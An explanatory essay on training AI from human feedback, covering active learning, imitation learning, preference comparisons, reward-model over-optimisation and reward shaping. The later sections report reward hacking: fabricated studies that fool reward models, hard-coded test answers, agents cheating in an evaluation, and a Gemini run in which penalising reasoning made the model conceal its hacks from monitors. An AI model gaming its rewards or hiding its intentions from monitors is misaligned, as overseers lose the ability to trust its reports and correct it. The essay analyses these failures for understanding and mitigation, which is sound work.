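In active learning, the algorithm picks the cases to label. The standard example is finding a cut-off on a line. Suppose every message on a website has a rudeness score between 0 and 1, and a moderator removes all messages above some cut-off. The moderator doesn't know the cut-off as a number but can say "keep" or "remove" for any message.

The first question is about a message at 0.5. If the answer is "keep", the cut-off must be higher, so the next question is about 0.75. Each answer halves the interval that could contain the cut-off, so after ten answers it is 1/1,024 wide, just under 0.001. With randomly chosen messages, the nearest labelled message on each side of the cut-off is about 1/n away after n labels, so the same precision takes on the order of 1,000 labels. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the general result that learning a cut-off from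 random examples requires at least on the order of 1/ε labels, where ε is the permitted error. Halving requires about log₂(1/ε). For an error of one in a million, halving therefore needs about 20 labels, while random examples need at least on the order of a million.

Random labels are wasteful because the learner could already predict most of them. After 100 random labels, the interval in doubt is about 0.02 wide, so the learner can predict roughly 98 of the next 100 and gains no information from those. A question about the middle of the interval has two equally likely answers, so its answer gives one bit of information.

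### Where the gain shrinks or disappears

The halving method depends on correct answers. If the moderator answers "remove" by mistake at 0.5, the search discards the half that contains the cut-off and never returns to it. With a 20% error rate, all ten answers are right only 11% of the time. Asking each question 11 times and taking the majority answer raises the chance of a fully correct search to 89%, but takes 110 labels.

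That repair assumes that errors are independent and equally common everywhere. Real moderators disagree most about messages close to the cut-off, which are the ones the search selects. If a message divides people evenly, repeating the question won't settle it. *Activized Learning* (2011) proves that this kind of noise can remove the advantage of active learning. It describes noisy problems in which the chance of a "yes" rises steadily along the line, and a method using random labels needs on the order of 1/ε of them. Every active method has at least one such problem on which it achieves no better rate.

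Some problems require many judgements even when every judgement is correct. Suppose a machine has a setting that ranges from 0 to 1, and it fails only within a band 0.001 wide. Each test that finds no failure rules out only a tiny part of the range, so finding the band may take about 1,000 tests, however cleverly the algorithm picks them.

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) finds that active learning clearly helps when s is much smaller than d/ε. The quantity d measures how flexible the set of candidate rules is, and s is the largest number of cases on which the rule could change one at a time while staying the same on all the others. For the rudeness cut-off, s is 2 and d/ε is 1,000, so the gain is large. For the failing machine, s and d/ε are both about 1,000, so there is little gain. When each label may be wrong with probability up to β, s must be much smaller than (1 − 2β)d/ε,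 which at β = 0.4 is a fifth of d/ε.

Choosing which cases to label can also help little when a rule combines several ranges. A comfortable bath might mean a temperature between 36 and 39 degrees and a depth between 30 and 50 centimetres, which is a rectangle on a chart. *Auditing* (2013) proves that if even the best rectangle gets a fraction η of cases wrong, any active method that works for every distribution of cases needs on the order of d/η labels, where d is the number of dimensions. This is not many fewer than random labelling needs.

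Ideally, one method would do nearly as well as possible on every problem. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) comes close for questions with two possible answers. If the best method needs m labels, its method needs on the order of m × log|H|, where |H| is the number of candidate rules. Price and Zhou also show that doing better in general is computationally intractable. For 1,000 possible cut-offs, the logarithm is about 10. A neural network with a billion 16-bit weights has up to 2^(16 billion) settings, so its logarithm could reach 16 billion. The guarantee would then be of no practical use, so for large models we have to rely on experiments.

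### When the person picks the examples

A moderator who knows that the cut-off is 0.62 can teach it with two labelled messages, one just below 0.62 and one just above, instead of waiting for ten questions. This is machine teaching, in which the person picks the examples as well as labelling them.

Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, tested whether ordinary people can do it. In their first experiment, 160 people recruited online taught a simulated robot to recognise a type of cartoon face. In the larger version of the task, a face had 16 features with two possible values each. A face was "angry" if its brows were raised at the outer ends and its mouth turned down, whatever its other features. For each feature, a rule can require one value, require the other or allow either, so the robot starts with 3¹⁶ possible rules, about 43 million.

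Four examples are enough to single out the right one:

1. Show one angry face.
2. Reverse all 14 irrelevant features and show the result, which is still angry. This proves that none of the 14 matters.
3. Change only the brows and show a face that is not angry.
4. Restore the brows, change only the mouth and show another face that is not angry.

An algorithm limited to yes-or-no questions would need at least 26 in the worst case, because 25 answers can distinguish only about 34 million rules. The teacher does better by choosing informative cases directly. If eight features mattered, only one random face in 256 would fit the rule, so an algorithm might search for a long time to find one, while the teacher can draw one immediately.

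Half of the participants received these steps as instructions. The others had only the promise of extra pay for the best-trained robot. After as many examples as a perfect teacher would need, robots with instructed teachers classified 82% of faces correctly, compared with 39% for the other robots. Each robot answered "not sure" unless every remaining rule agreed, so its accuracy started at zero. Of the 80 teachers in each group, 17 instructed teachers and one uninstructed teacher taught optimally. Most of the instructed group made mistakes, often because they forgot which features they had already changed, and many did not notice their mistakes.

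Full instructions like these exist only for a few kinds of rule, so Cakmak and Thomaz also tried advising people more generally to vary the positive examples and make the negative ones near misses. With the same faces, this worked better than no advice but less well than the exact steps, partly because people did not know when to stop. In a third experiment, people chose pictures to teach the difference between polar bears and other animals. Advice improved accuracy after five examples, but the groups with and without it both ended close to perfect. In the last experiment, people drew Greek letters with a mouse, and those who received advice finished sooner with a more accurate classifier.

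Cakmak and Thomaz suspect that people teach machines badly without help because they assume the machine learns as a person would. Many participants changed one irrelevant feature at a time, which would help a human pupil keep track but wastes examples on an algorithm that compares all 16 features at once. Others began with typical, easy cases. Some chose a panda as a near miss for a polar bear, although the classifier used only colour and the panda's colours were not especially close to the polar bear's.

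People can learn to teach some algorithms through practice, without instructions. In *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues, 2021), 800 people taught coloured maps to a computer by clicking on eight points per map. Half of them taught a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which gives each place the colour of the closest click. They improved over the 12 maps, beating random clicking from the second map if their earlier clicks stayed visible, but only from the seventh if the clicks were hidden. The other half taught a decision tree, which divides the map with a series of if-then rules. They also beat random clicking, but showed no reliable improvement with practice when their earlier clicks stayed visible.

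Both of these algorithms are far simpler than a modern network. People could see the effect of each click, yet they found it easy to learn how to teach only one of the two. The effect of a single example on a large language model is harder to see because it is small and spread over billions of weights. Teaching also requires someone who already knows the right answer, and developers often train models for abilities that no person has.

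### People as labelling machines

Active learning reduces the number of labels needed by choosing which examples people see. Natarajan and colleagues object that it assumes people like to act as "efficient labeling machines". An expert who only answers questions cannot explain a reason, mention a case the algorithm has missed or point out that the categories are wrong. For example, a doctor who knows that a drug is dangerous for anyone with a certain condition could tell a colleague so in one sentence, but a labelling system has to infer the rule from labels on many separate patients.

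The objection rests on argument and examples, with no measurement of how much knowledge a labelling system loses. But it does identify effort that label counts leave out. Borderline cases are slower and more tiring to judge than obvious ones, so a method that halves the number of labels may not halve the hours of work.

In the face experiment, people found the first two steps easy but lost track during the near misses, so Cakmak and Thomaz suggest dividing the job between the person and the algorithm. The person could provide the two contrasting angry faces, and the algorithm could then query the person about the remaining features one by one. The total number of examples would still be optimal, and the person would not have to remember anything.

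### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

The choice of cases matters even more when one action affects what comes next. A careful driver almost always keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so a learning algorithm that copies the driver sees few or no examples of a car near the edge. If it drifts towards the edge, it is likely to make another mistake and drift further.

Suppose a copied policy has a 0.1% chance of making its first mistake at each step, and gets every later step wrong once it has made one. Over 100 steps it makes 4.9 mistakes on average. Over 200 steps it makes 18.8, nearly four times as many. A policy that recovers at once would average 0.1 and 0.2. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a general bound of T²ε on the extra cost of plain copying, where T is the number of steps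 and ε is the error rate on the states, or situations, that the expert encounters.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. An expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task itself.
3. The expert labels each state the learner reached with the action they would have taken there.
4. The learner trains again on all the data so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

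The training data soon includes the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to, and how to recover from them. The bound on the extra cost becomes roughly uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards, T is the length of the task, and ε is now the error rate on the states that the learners visited during training. If u stays small, the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T.

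Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game with a floating track, where a badly steered kart falls off. A person provided the correct steering. When the learner trained only on laps that person drove, extra laps did not reduce its falls. The laps were too similar and contained no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the learner almost never fell after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never after 15. At five steering decisions a second and about 1,000 a lap, 15 rounds take about 50 minutes of driving.

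The linear bound depends on several assumptions:

- Mistakes must be recoverable. If one wrong turn sends a truck over a cliff, u is as large as T and the growth is quadratic again.
- Some policy available to the learner must do well on the states that the learners visit.
- The training method must do nearly as well over time as the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues prove this for a class of simple, bowl-shaped (strongly convex) losses, which does not include the loss of a deep network.
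- The expert must be able to give the right action in any state, including strange ones that no expert would get into.

Later theory made plain copying look better than this. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied copying with the same logarithmic loss as language-model pretraining. They showed that the learner's reward falls short of the expert's by at most on the order of R × log|Π| / n, where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| the number of candidate policies and n the number of recorded runs. Task length affects this bound only through R, so if each step can earn one point, the shortfall grows at most linearly with length, even without corrections from the expert. They also proved that interaction with the expert cannot improve on this in general.

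Their result has conditions too: the candidate policies must include the expert's, one policy must serve for every step, and the expert must always do the same thing in the same state. They found that if the expert's actions vary, as people's do, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from. The racing game probably broke the first condition as well, because its learner calculated the steering as a weighted sum of pixel values, and a human driver's steering is unlikely to fit such a formula.

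Foster and colleagues measured cost in whole recorded runs. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, measured it in individual labelled states and reached a different conclusion. In their analysis, corrections have the better guarantee if the price of a corrected state, divided by the price of a recorded one, is much less than R/μ. Here R is the possible reward and μ, like u above, is the most reward a single mistake can lose. If R is 1,000 and μ is 10, R/μ is 100, so corrections would be worth buying at many times the price of recordings, up to a limit somewhere below 100 times.

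In four simulated robot-control tasks of 1,000 steps each, Li and Zhang's method generally matched or beat copying with half as many labels, though its advantage was smaller on the easier tasks. The expert labels came from trained networks, so the tests give little evidence of how accurately a person can label one frozen moment of a robot's movement. On real machines, a person often watches and takes over when trouble starts, and Li and Zhang note that recording this short intervention may take less work than labelling each of its states separately. They also analysed a mixed method that starts from recordings and then adds corrections, which suits projects such as self-driving cars where recordings already exist.

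### Comparing a model's own answers

For many tasks nobody can easily demonstrate the best action, but people can still tell which of two attempts is better. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the modern form of this idea to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, whose method learned from comparisons and later became a core technique for language models. A reward model gives each answer a number r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

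e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the prediction is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices.

In the simplest arrangement, people compare answers from the starting model and the developers train on the results once. This has the same weakness as recording only the expert's laps, because the model being trained soon produces answers unlike any that people compared. Developers can instead keep collecting comparisons of the current model's answers, which also lets them choose which pairs people compare.

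Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind did both with a 9-billion-parameter model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). The model writes 16 answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict which answer in a pair would win, and the algorithm sends the pair on which their predictions vary most to be judged. One prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", since a choice between them would have taught the model almost nothing about the comment. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

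With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched the simplest setup's results with 200,000. Part of the gain came from using fresh answers and from adding a small constant to the training signal, which prevented the sudden collapse that had spoiled earlier attempts at continuous training. Choosing which pairs to compare improved results further.

The comparisons came from a larger reward model trained on real human feedback, which stood in for people. It chose at random with the probabilities given by the formula above, so its errors had the form that the learner assumed. The same model also judged the final results. Real raters get tired, misread and disagree in ways the formula doesn't capture. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons would be as effective as a billion, but this extrapolates to 5,000 times more data than they used, so the tenfold saving is the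 more credible figure.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing which pairs of answers to use in preference tuning. The researchers trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. They picked pairs either at random or by an active-learning rule, in both cases from fresh answers by the current model. The active-learning rule gave no consistent advantage, and each round took about 20 times as long. They suggest that random samples work well because a pretrained model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough.

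Active selection did prevent some failures. When the smallest Gemma model was trained on harmlessness, random selection cut its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the score hardly changed. The difference between the two methods was much smaller for stronger starting models.

The two teams also chose pairs differently. Asghari and colleagues looked for pairs on which predictions disagreed. Oh and colleagues tested a rule that picks prompts on which the model's answers are uncertain, then takes the pairs with the largest gap in estimated reward. But when the gap is large, the model already expects one answer to win. At a gap of 3, the formula predicts the winner with 95% confidence, so the judgement carries only 0.28 bits of information unless the model is confidently wrong. This may explain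 part of the conflict, though the teams also used different models and training methods, and neither used human raters. Zhao and Jun (2026) also argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that standard selection rules suit comparisons badly, and their own rules needed fewer labels on real preference data.

### A few hundred expert labels

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a study that used human labels. The team trained models to detect ads that break Google's rules, such as clickbait. Fewer than 1% of ads in normal traffic are clickbait, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than ten on average.

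A language model not yet trained for the task first labels a large set of ads as clickbait or harmless. The algorithm then groups similar ads, finds where the two labels overlap, and sends experts pairs of very similar ads with different labels. These pairs are like the messages just above and below the rudeness cut-off. The experts' answers train the next version of the model, and the process repeats. The language model's rough first guess indicates where to look, whereas the failing machine needed 1,000 tests because it had no such guide.

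Krause and Chang measured success by Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two people each mark 5% of ads as clickbait at random, they agree 90.5% of the time. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so two reviewers who each mark 5% of ads and agree on 95% of all ads have a kappa of only 0.47. The scores below show how well each model agreed with the experts.

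| Model and task | About 100,000 crowd labels | About 250 to 450 chosen expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved by 55–65% with 200 to 400 times fewer labels. The smaller one only matched its earlier score, so a model may need to be capable enough before better labels help it. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to bigger models in Google's production systems, for which Krause and Chang give no scores.

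This comparison changed three things at once. The chosen ads were more informative, about 40% of them were clickbait instead of 5%, and experts labelled them instead of crowd workers. Experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one, while crowd workers agreed with the experts at only 0.59 and 0.41. Without a test in which experts label random ads, we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing the ads well. Krause and Chang report that labels need a kappa above about 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably, and their own experts fell just short of that on the harder task.

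## What happens to a reward that people write or judge

Unlike an ad classifier, which sorts ads that other people have made, a reward model scores a learner that changes after every round of scores. The learner moves towards whatever scored well, so it can come to repeat behaviour that the reward model scored too highly, even if such mistakes were rare at first.

### From one comparison to a policy

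Imagine two replies to someone with a headache. Reply A suggests rest and says when to see a doctor. Reply B is longer and more confident but leaves out the warning. A rater picks A, although the reward model had given A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 1.5. The formula for predicting a rater's choice, known as the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on the difference between the scores, so it can also take the form

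P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Here it gives a 38% chance that a rater prefers A. The loss is −log 0.38, or 0.97, and its slope is −0.62 with respect to A's score and +0.62 with respect to B's. If an update could move the scores directly at a learning rate of 0.5, A would rise to 1.31, B would fall to 1.19, and the predicted chance would rise to 53%. A real update changes the network's weights instead. The network uses the same weights to score every other answer, so the rater's choice also affects the scores of answers that nobody has compared.

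The policy then trains on these scores. As in the Diplomacy programs, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β), where π₀ is its probability under the starting model. Suppose A scores one point higher than B, which means about 73% of raters would choose A, and the starting model writes the two equally often. At β = 0.5, the trained policy writes A 88% of the time. At β = 0.1, it writes A more than 99.99% of the time, so users would almost never see B even though more than a quarter of raters would choose it.

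### Mistakes by raters and by the reward model

Random mistakes by raters do harm, but more data can average them out. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters. In some runs it picked the better answer with the Bradley–Terry probability instead of every time, so 33.6% of its 300,000 labels differed from the error-free ones. Smaller reward models trained on these labels still improved with more data, in much the same pattern as with error-free labels.

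A bias that raters share does not average out. If most of them favour longer answers, more comparisons teach the reward model that bias more precisely. Developers can correct for a shared bias only if someone has already thought of it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, to limit length bias in its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset.

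The reward model can also learn the wrong thing from correct judgements. If the better medical replies in its data usually mention a doctor, it may learn to reward the word "doctor" even in answers about bicycles. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop performance from falling after too much training, and may have made the fall worse.

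### How training finds the mistakes

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that the true quality of answers has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model adds an independent random error with the same average and standard deviation. With 16 answers, the winner's score averages 2.50. Only half of that is quality, and the rest is error, because an answer that the reward model overrates is more likely to win.

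Errors of this kind waste effort, but choosing from more answers still improves quality. Rare large errors can do more damage. Suppose one answer in 1,000 cites invented studies, the reward model scores such answers above all others, and their true quality is −1.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one cites invented studies | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
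| 16 | 1.6% | 1.21 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.21 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | −0.98 |

Every row uses the same reward model, which helps when it chooses among 100 answers but does harm when it chooses among 5,000. A developer who tested it on a few hundred random answers would probably miss the error.

Reinforcement learning can reach the same error with fewer samples. When the policy first invents a study, that attempt scores far higher than the rest of its group, and the update makes similar attempts more likely. After several such updates, the policy invents studies more often than once in 1,000 attempts.

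### The over-optimisation laws of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall. Human judgements would have been too expensive for so many measurements, so they treated one reward model as the true, or "gold", standard. They used it to label comparisons and trained other reward models, called proxies, on those labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

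They measured optimisation by how far the policy π had moved from the starting model π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. A policy that always gives an answer the starting model gave 1% of the time has a KL of log 100, or 4.6. For best-of-n selection, KL is conventionally log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 answers. With d as the square root of KL, and reward measured from the starting model's level, the laws for true reward are

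- best-of-n selection: R = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data it was trained on. The true reward first rises with d because the a term dominates, then falls as the b term grows. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score would miss the decline.

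For best-of-n selection, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where KL is 6.25 and the true reward is 1.25. Reaching it requires choosing among about 1,400 answers. By d = 5, the gain has fallen back to zero. For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, where KL is 20 and the true reward is 1.79, and the gain falls back to zero at about d = 12. These constants are only examples, so they do not show that either method is better.

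### What later work confirms and corrects

Rafailov and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation and similar methods also over-optimise, even without a separate reward model. They measured true quality by GPT-4's judgement of which answers were better, and this measure followed the 2022 law for reinforcement learning quite closely. That law had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The evidence that quality rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the fall.

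Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the constants change with the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derived a limit that includes it:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, K is the KL the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and, in this model, give no information about the others. About 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt. The best of n random draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ√(2 log n) above the average, so even a perfect reader of the data can't expect to do better than this with n = 2pM.

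With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 3.90, however far the policy moves. A million comparisons, ten times as many, raise the limit by only 14%, to 4.45. The calculation also suggests that with 100,000 comparisons, the policy should move no further than a KL of 7.6, where the two limits meet, because moving further adds risk without raising the limit on the gain.

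Aouad and colleagues tested how the best true reward depends on the number of comparisons, M, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. For the larger proxies, the √(log M) curve fit significantly better than all the others.

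The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the slow growth could therefore come from adding topics. Aouad and colleagues chose or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written instead of training a policy, and they used no human ratings. Their theory assumes the pairs are fixed in advance, so active methods such as the one from Asghari and colleagues might do better.

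### Penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty helps because the reward model is more reliable on answers like those of the starting model. But it penalizes a good new solution as much as equally unusual nonsense. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight at 0.001 for its reasoning training. At that weight, it would take a KL of 1,000 to cancel the reward of 1 for a correct answer, so the penalty barely limited how far the model could move over a run. A weight that low makes sense only if the reward is very hard to exploit.

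Gao and colleagues found that the penalty limited how far the policy moved, much as stopping training early would. At a given KL, a policy trained with the penalty reached a higher proxy score but no higher true reward.

Stopping early requires no extra computation, but the reward model's score doesn't show when the quality of the answers peaks. The developer needs a separate measure, such as people comparing answers from successive checkpoints, which uses more of the already scarce human judgements. The developer can also train several reward models and distrust answers that they score differently. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such groups reduced over-optimisation. However, all the reward models are trained on judgements from the same raters, so their scores will tend to agree even where the raters share an error.

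### Automatic checks and DeepSeek's choice

DeepSeek used automatic checks instead of learned reward models for reasoning because it had observed that learned models were vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

For the finished R1, DeepSeek still needed learned rewards for general replies, but it restricted their use. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400, to limit reward hacking. R1-Zero's training on automatic checks had lasted 26 times as long as those 400 steps. DeepSeek does not present 400 steps as a general limit, and a better reward model might allow more.

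Automatic checks have their own errors. A check on a final answer gives full reward to a solution that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out. A sorting program can pass three unit tests by recognising the three test lists and returning stored answers, even if it can't sort any other list. A learner that tries millions of programs is far more likely to find such a program than a person writing a single one. The designer can add more tests or generate them at random, but still has to anticipate what the learner might exploit.

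Developers have made progress against this kind of cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan, which gave AI agents chances to cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while several other companies' models cheated more than 10% of the time. Even at 0.8%, an agent would cheat about four times in 500 opportunities, and Gray Swan notes that agents meet many such opportunities in a day's work. The scenarios also cover only cheating that the testers knew how to detect.

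### Rewards for steps

An outcome reward depends only on the result of an attempt. If a 30-step proof fails because of step 12, an outcome reward makes all 30 steps less likely, including the 11 good ones that came first. A process reward scores each step, so the correction can target step 12.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled about 800,000 individual steps in a model's solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. When used to pick one of many solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on outcomes. The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the step labels may not account for the whole difference. The experiment also used the reward models only to select finished solutions.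 Training a policy against the step rewards would have tested them harder.

Labelling each step takes much more human work than checking final answers, and people can only judge steps they understand. A mathematician might mark a valid but unfamiliar move as wrong, which would push the learner back towards familiar methods. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek ruled out learned rewards for both steps and outcomes.

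Step rewards also create a new way to hack the reward. If each correct step earns one point, a five-step proof earns five points, and the same proof with 45 true but pointless remarks added earns 50.

### Which bonuses are safe

The padded proof is an example of an old problem in reinforcement learning. When the main reward comes rarely, designers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Consider a robot that starts at position A in a corridor with one other position, B, and an exit beyond B. Leaving through the exit earns 10 points and ends the episode. A reward at each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the same reward one step earlier. This factor is called the discount and written γ. Walking from A to B and then out therefore earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

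To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points whenever the robot moves from A to B. Walking straight out is now worth 3 + 9 = 12. But the robot can also step back to A without a penalty and collect the bonus again. Going back and forth forever earns 3 + 3 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.81² and so on, which totals 15.8, so the best policy is never to leave. The simulated frog that wandered instead of reaching the water had the same kind of reward.

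In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved which bonuses are safe whatever the task. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

to the reward for each move. The best policy is then the same as it was without the bonus. They also proved the converse: for any bonus that does not have this form, there is some task in which it changes the best policy.

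If A and the exit have a potential of 0 and B has a potential of 3, moving from A to B now earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7, and moving back earns 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3. The move back comes one step later, so it is discounted to −2.7 and the round trip earns 0. Leaving from B earns 10 − 3 = 7, so going straight from A through B to the exit is worth 2.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 9, the same as before any bonus was added.

This works for any path because the potentials cancel. A move into a state adds γ times its potential, and the next move subtracts the same amount, because that move comes one step later and is discounted by another factor of γ. If the potential at the end of the episode is zero, only −Φ(first state) remains. Every policy that starts from the same state gains or loses this same amount, so the order of the policies does not change.

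A good potential makes learning faster because the robot gets useful feedback on its first move. Even a badly chosen potential doesn't change which policy is best, though it may slow learning or leave a limited learner stuck with a worse policy. For the padded proof, a designer could use the estimated chance of finishing correctly as the potential, with no discount. A step that raises the chance from 40% to 70% then earns 0.3, and a pointless remark that leaves it at 70% earns nothing.

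The theorem guarantees only that shaping with a potential does not change which behavior is best under the original reward, so it does not help if that reward was wrong. DeepSeek's bonus for keeping to one language was meant to change which answers were best, and a potential could not have done that. Ordinary praise rarely follows a potential either, because a teacher who praises a step forward seldom takes back exactly as much when the pupil steps back.

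### AI critics that help raters

If raters judged more accurately, the reward model would learn fewer errors. A rater who reads 200 lines of code may miss a bug that a second reader would catch, and the reward model then learns to score the faulty program highly. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write criticisms of code for raters. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's criticisms to those written by people in 63% of cases, and the model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers.

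The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a rater to mark down good code. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, at least with that model and code of that difficulty.

The critic is itself trained on human judgements. If raters reward criticisms that sound convincing, the critic may learn to sound convincing about faults that are hard to verify. Raters can guard against this when a criticism names something they can check, such as an input that crashes the program, but they have no comparable test for a complaint that an essay lacks depth.

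### A penalty on written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, people can judge its reasoning as well as its answer. A model may write that it will skip the real task and hard-code the expected output, and a monitor that reads this can catch cheating that is invisible in the answer. Developers may also want to penalise such reasoning in training. An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, found that adding a reasoning monitor to the reward could make agents more capable and better behaved, as long as the optimisation was light.

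Google has since reported a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty of this kind reached the model's reasoning by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the company's safety work on its newest model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. In the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent during training, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

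If those features track the number of hacks, the model made 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model writing less about its hacks, and only a small part from the fall in the number it mentioned.

Penalizing reasoning that mentions a shortcut would train a model to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Suppose passing the check earns 1 point. A shortcut always passes, a proper attempt passes 60% of the time, and mentioning a shortcut in the reasoning loses 0.5 points. A shortcut that the model mentions then earns 0.5, while a proper attempt earns 0.6 on average, so the penalty seems to work. But a shortcut that the model doesn't mention still earns 1, so the designer has to fix the check to make the proper attempt the best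 choice.

One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a full-scale model. But in a similar Google run, where the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore the likely cause of the model's silence about hacks in the first run.

Google's policy is to avoid training against its reasoning monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to a passage of the report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Gemini 4 Argon*. Instead, it uses what the monitors find to repair the training tasks that allowed the cheating. This means developers must leave some bad reasoning unpunished while they look for its cause. DeepSeek's safety reward model for R1, by contrast, scored the reasoning together with the final reply. It was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe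 or unsafe. Google's result suggests that this scoring could teach a model to leave unsafe plans out of its reasoning, though the pressure on R1 was brief and had a different target.

### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton's proposal to reward measured consequences would keep experts' blind spots out of the reward, but a learner could still exploit the measurements. For example, if a tutoring program rewarded for exam results got hold of the questions and drilled pupils on them, marks would rise without any gain in understanding. Silver and Sutton rely on user feedback to correct this. Parents who discovered the drilling would complain, and their complaints would reduce the weight of marks in the reward.

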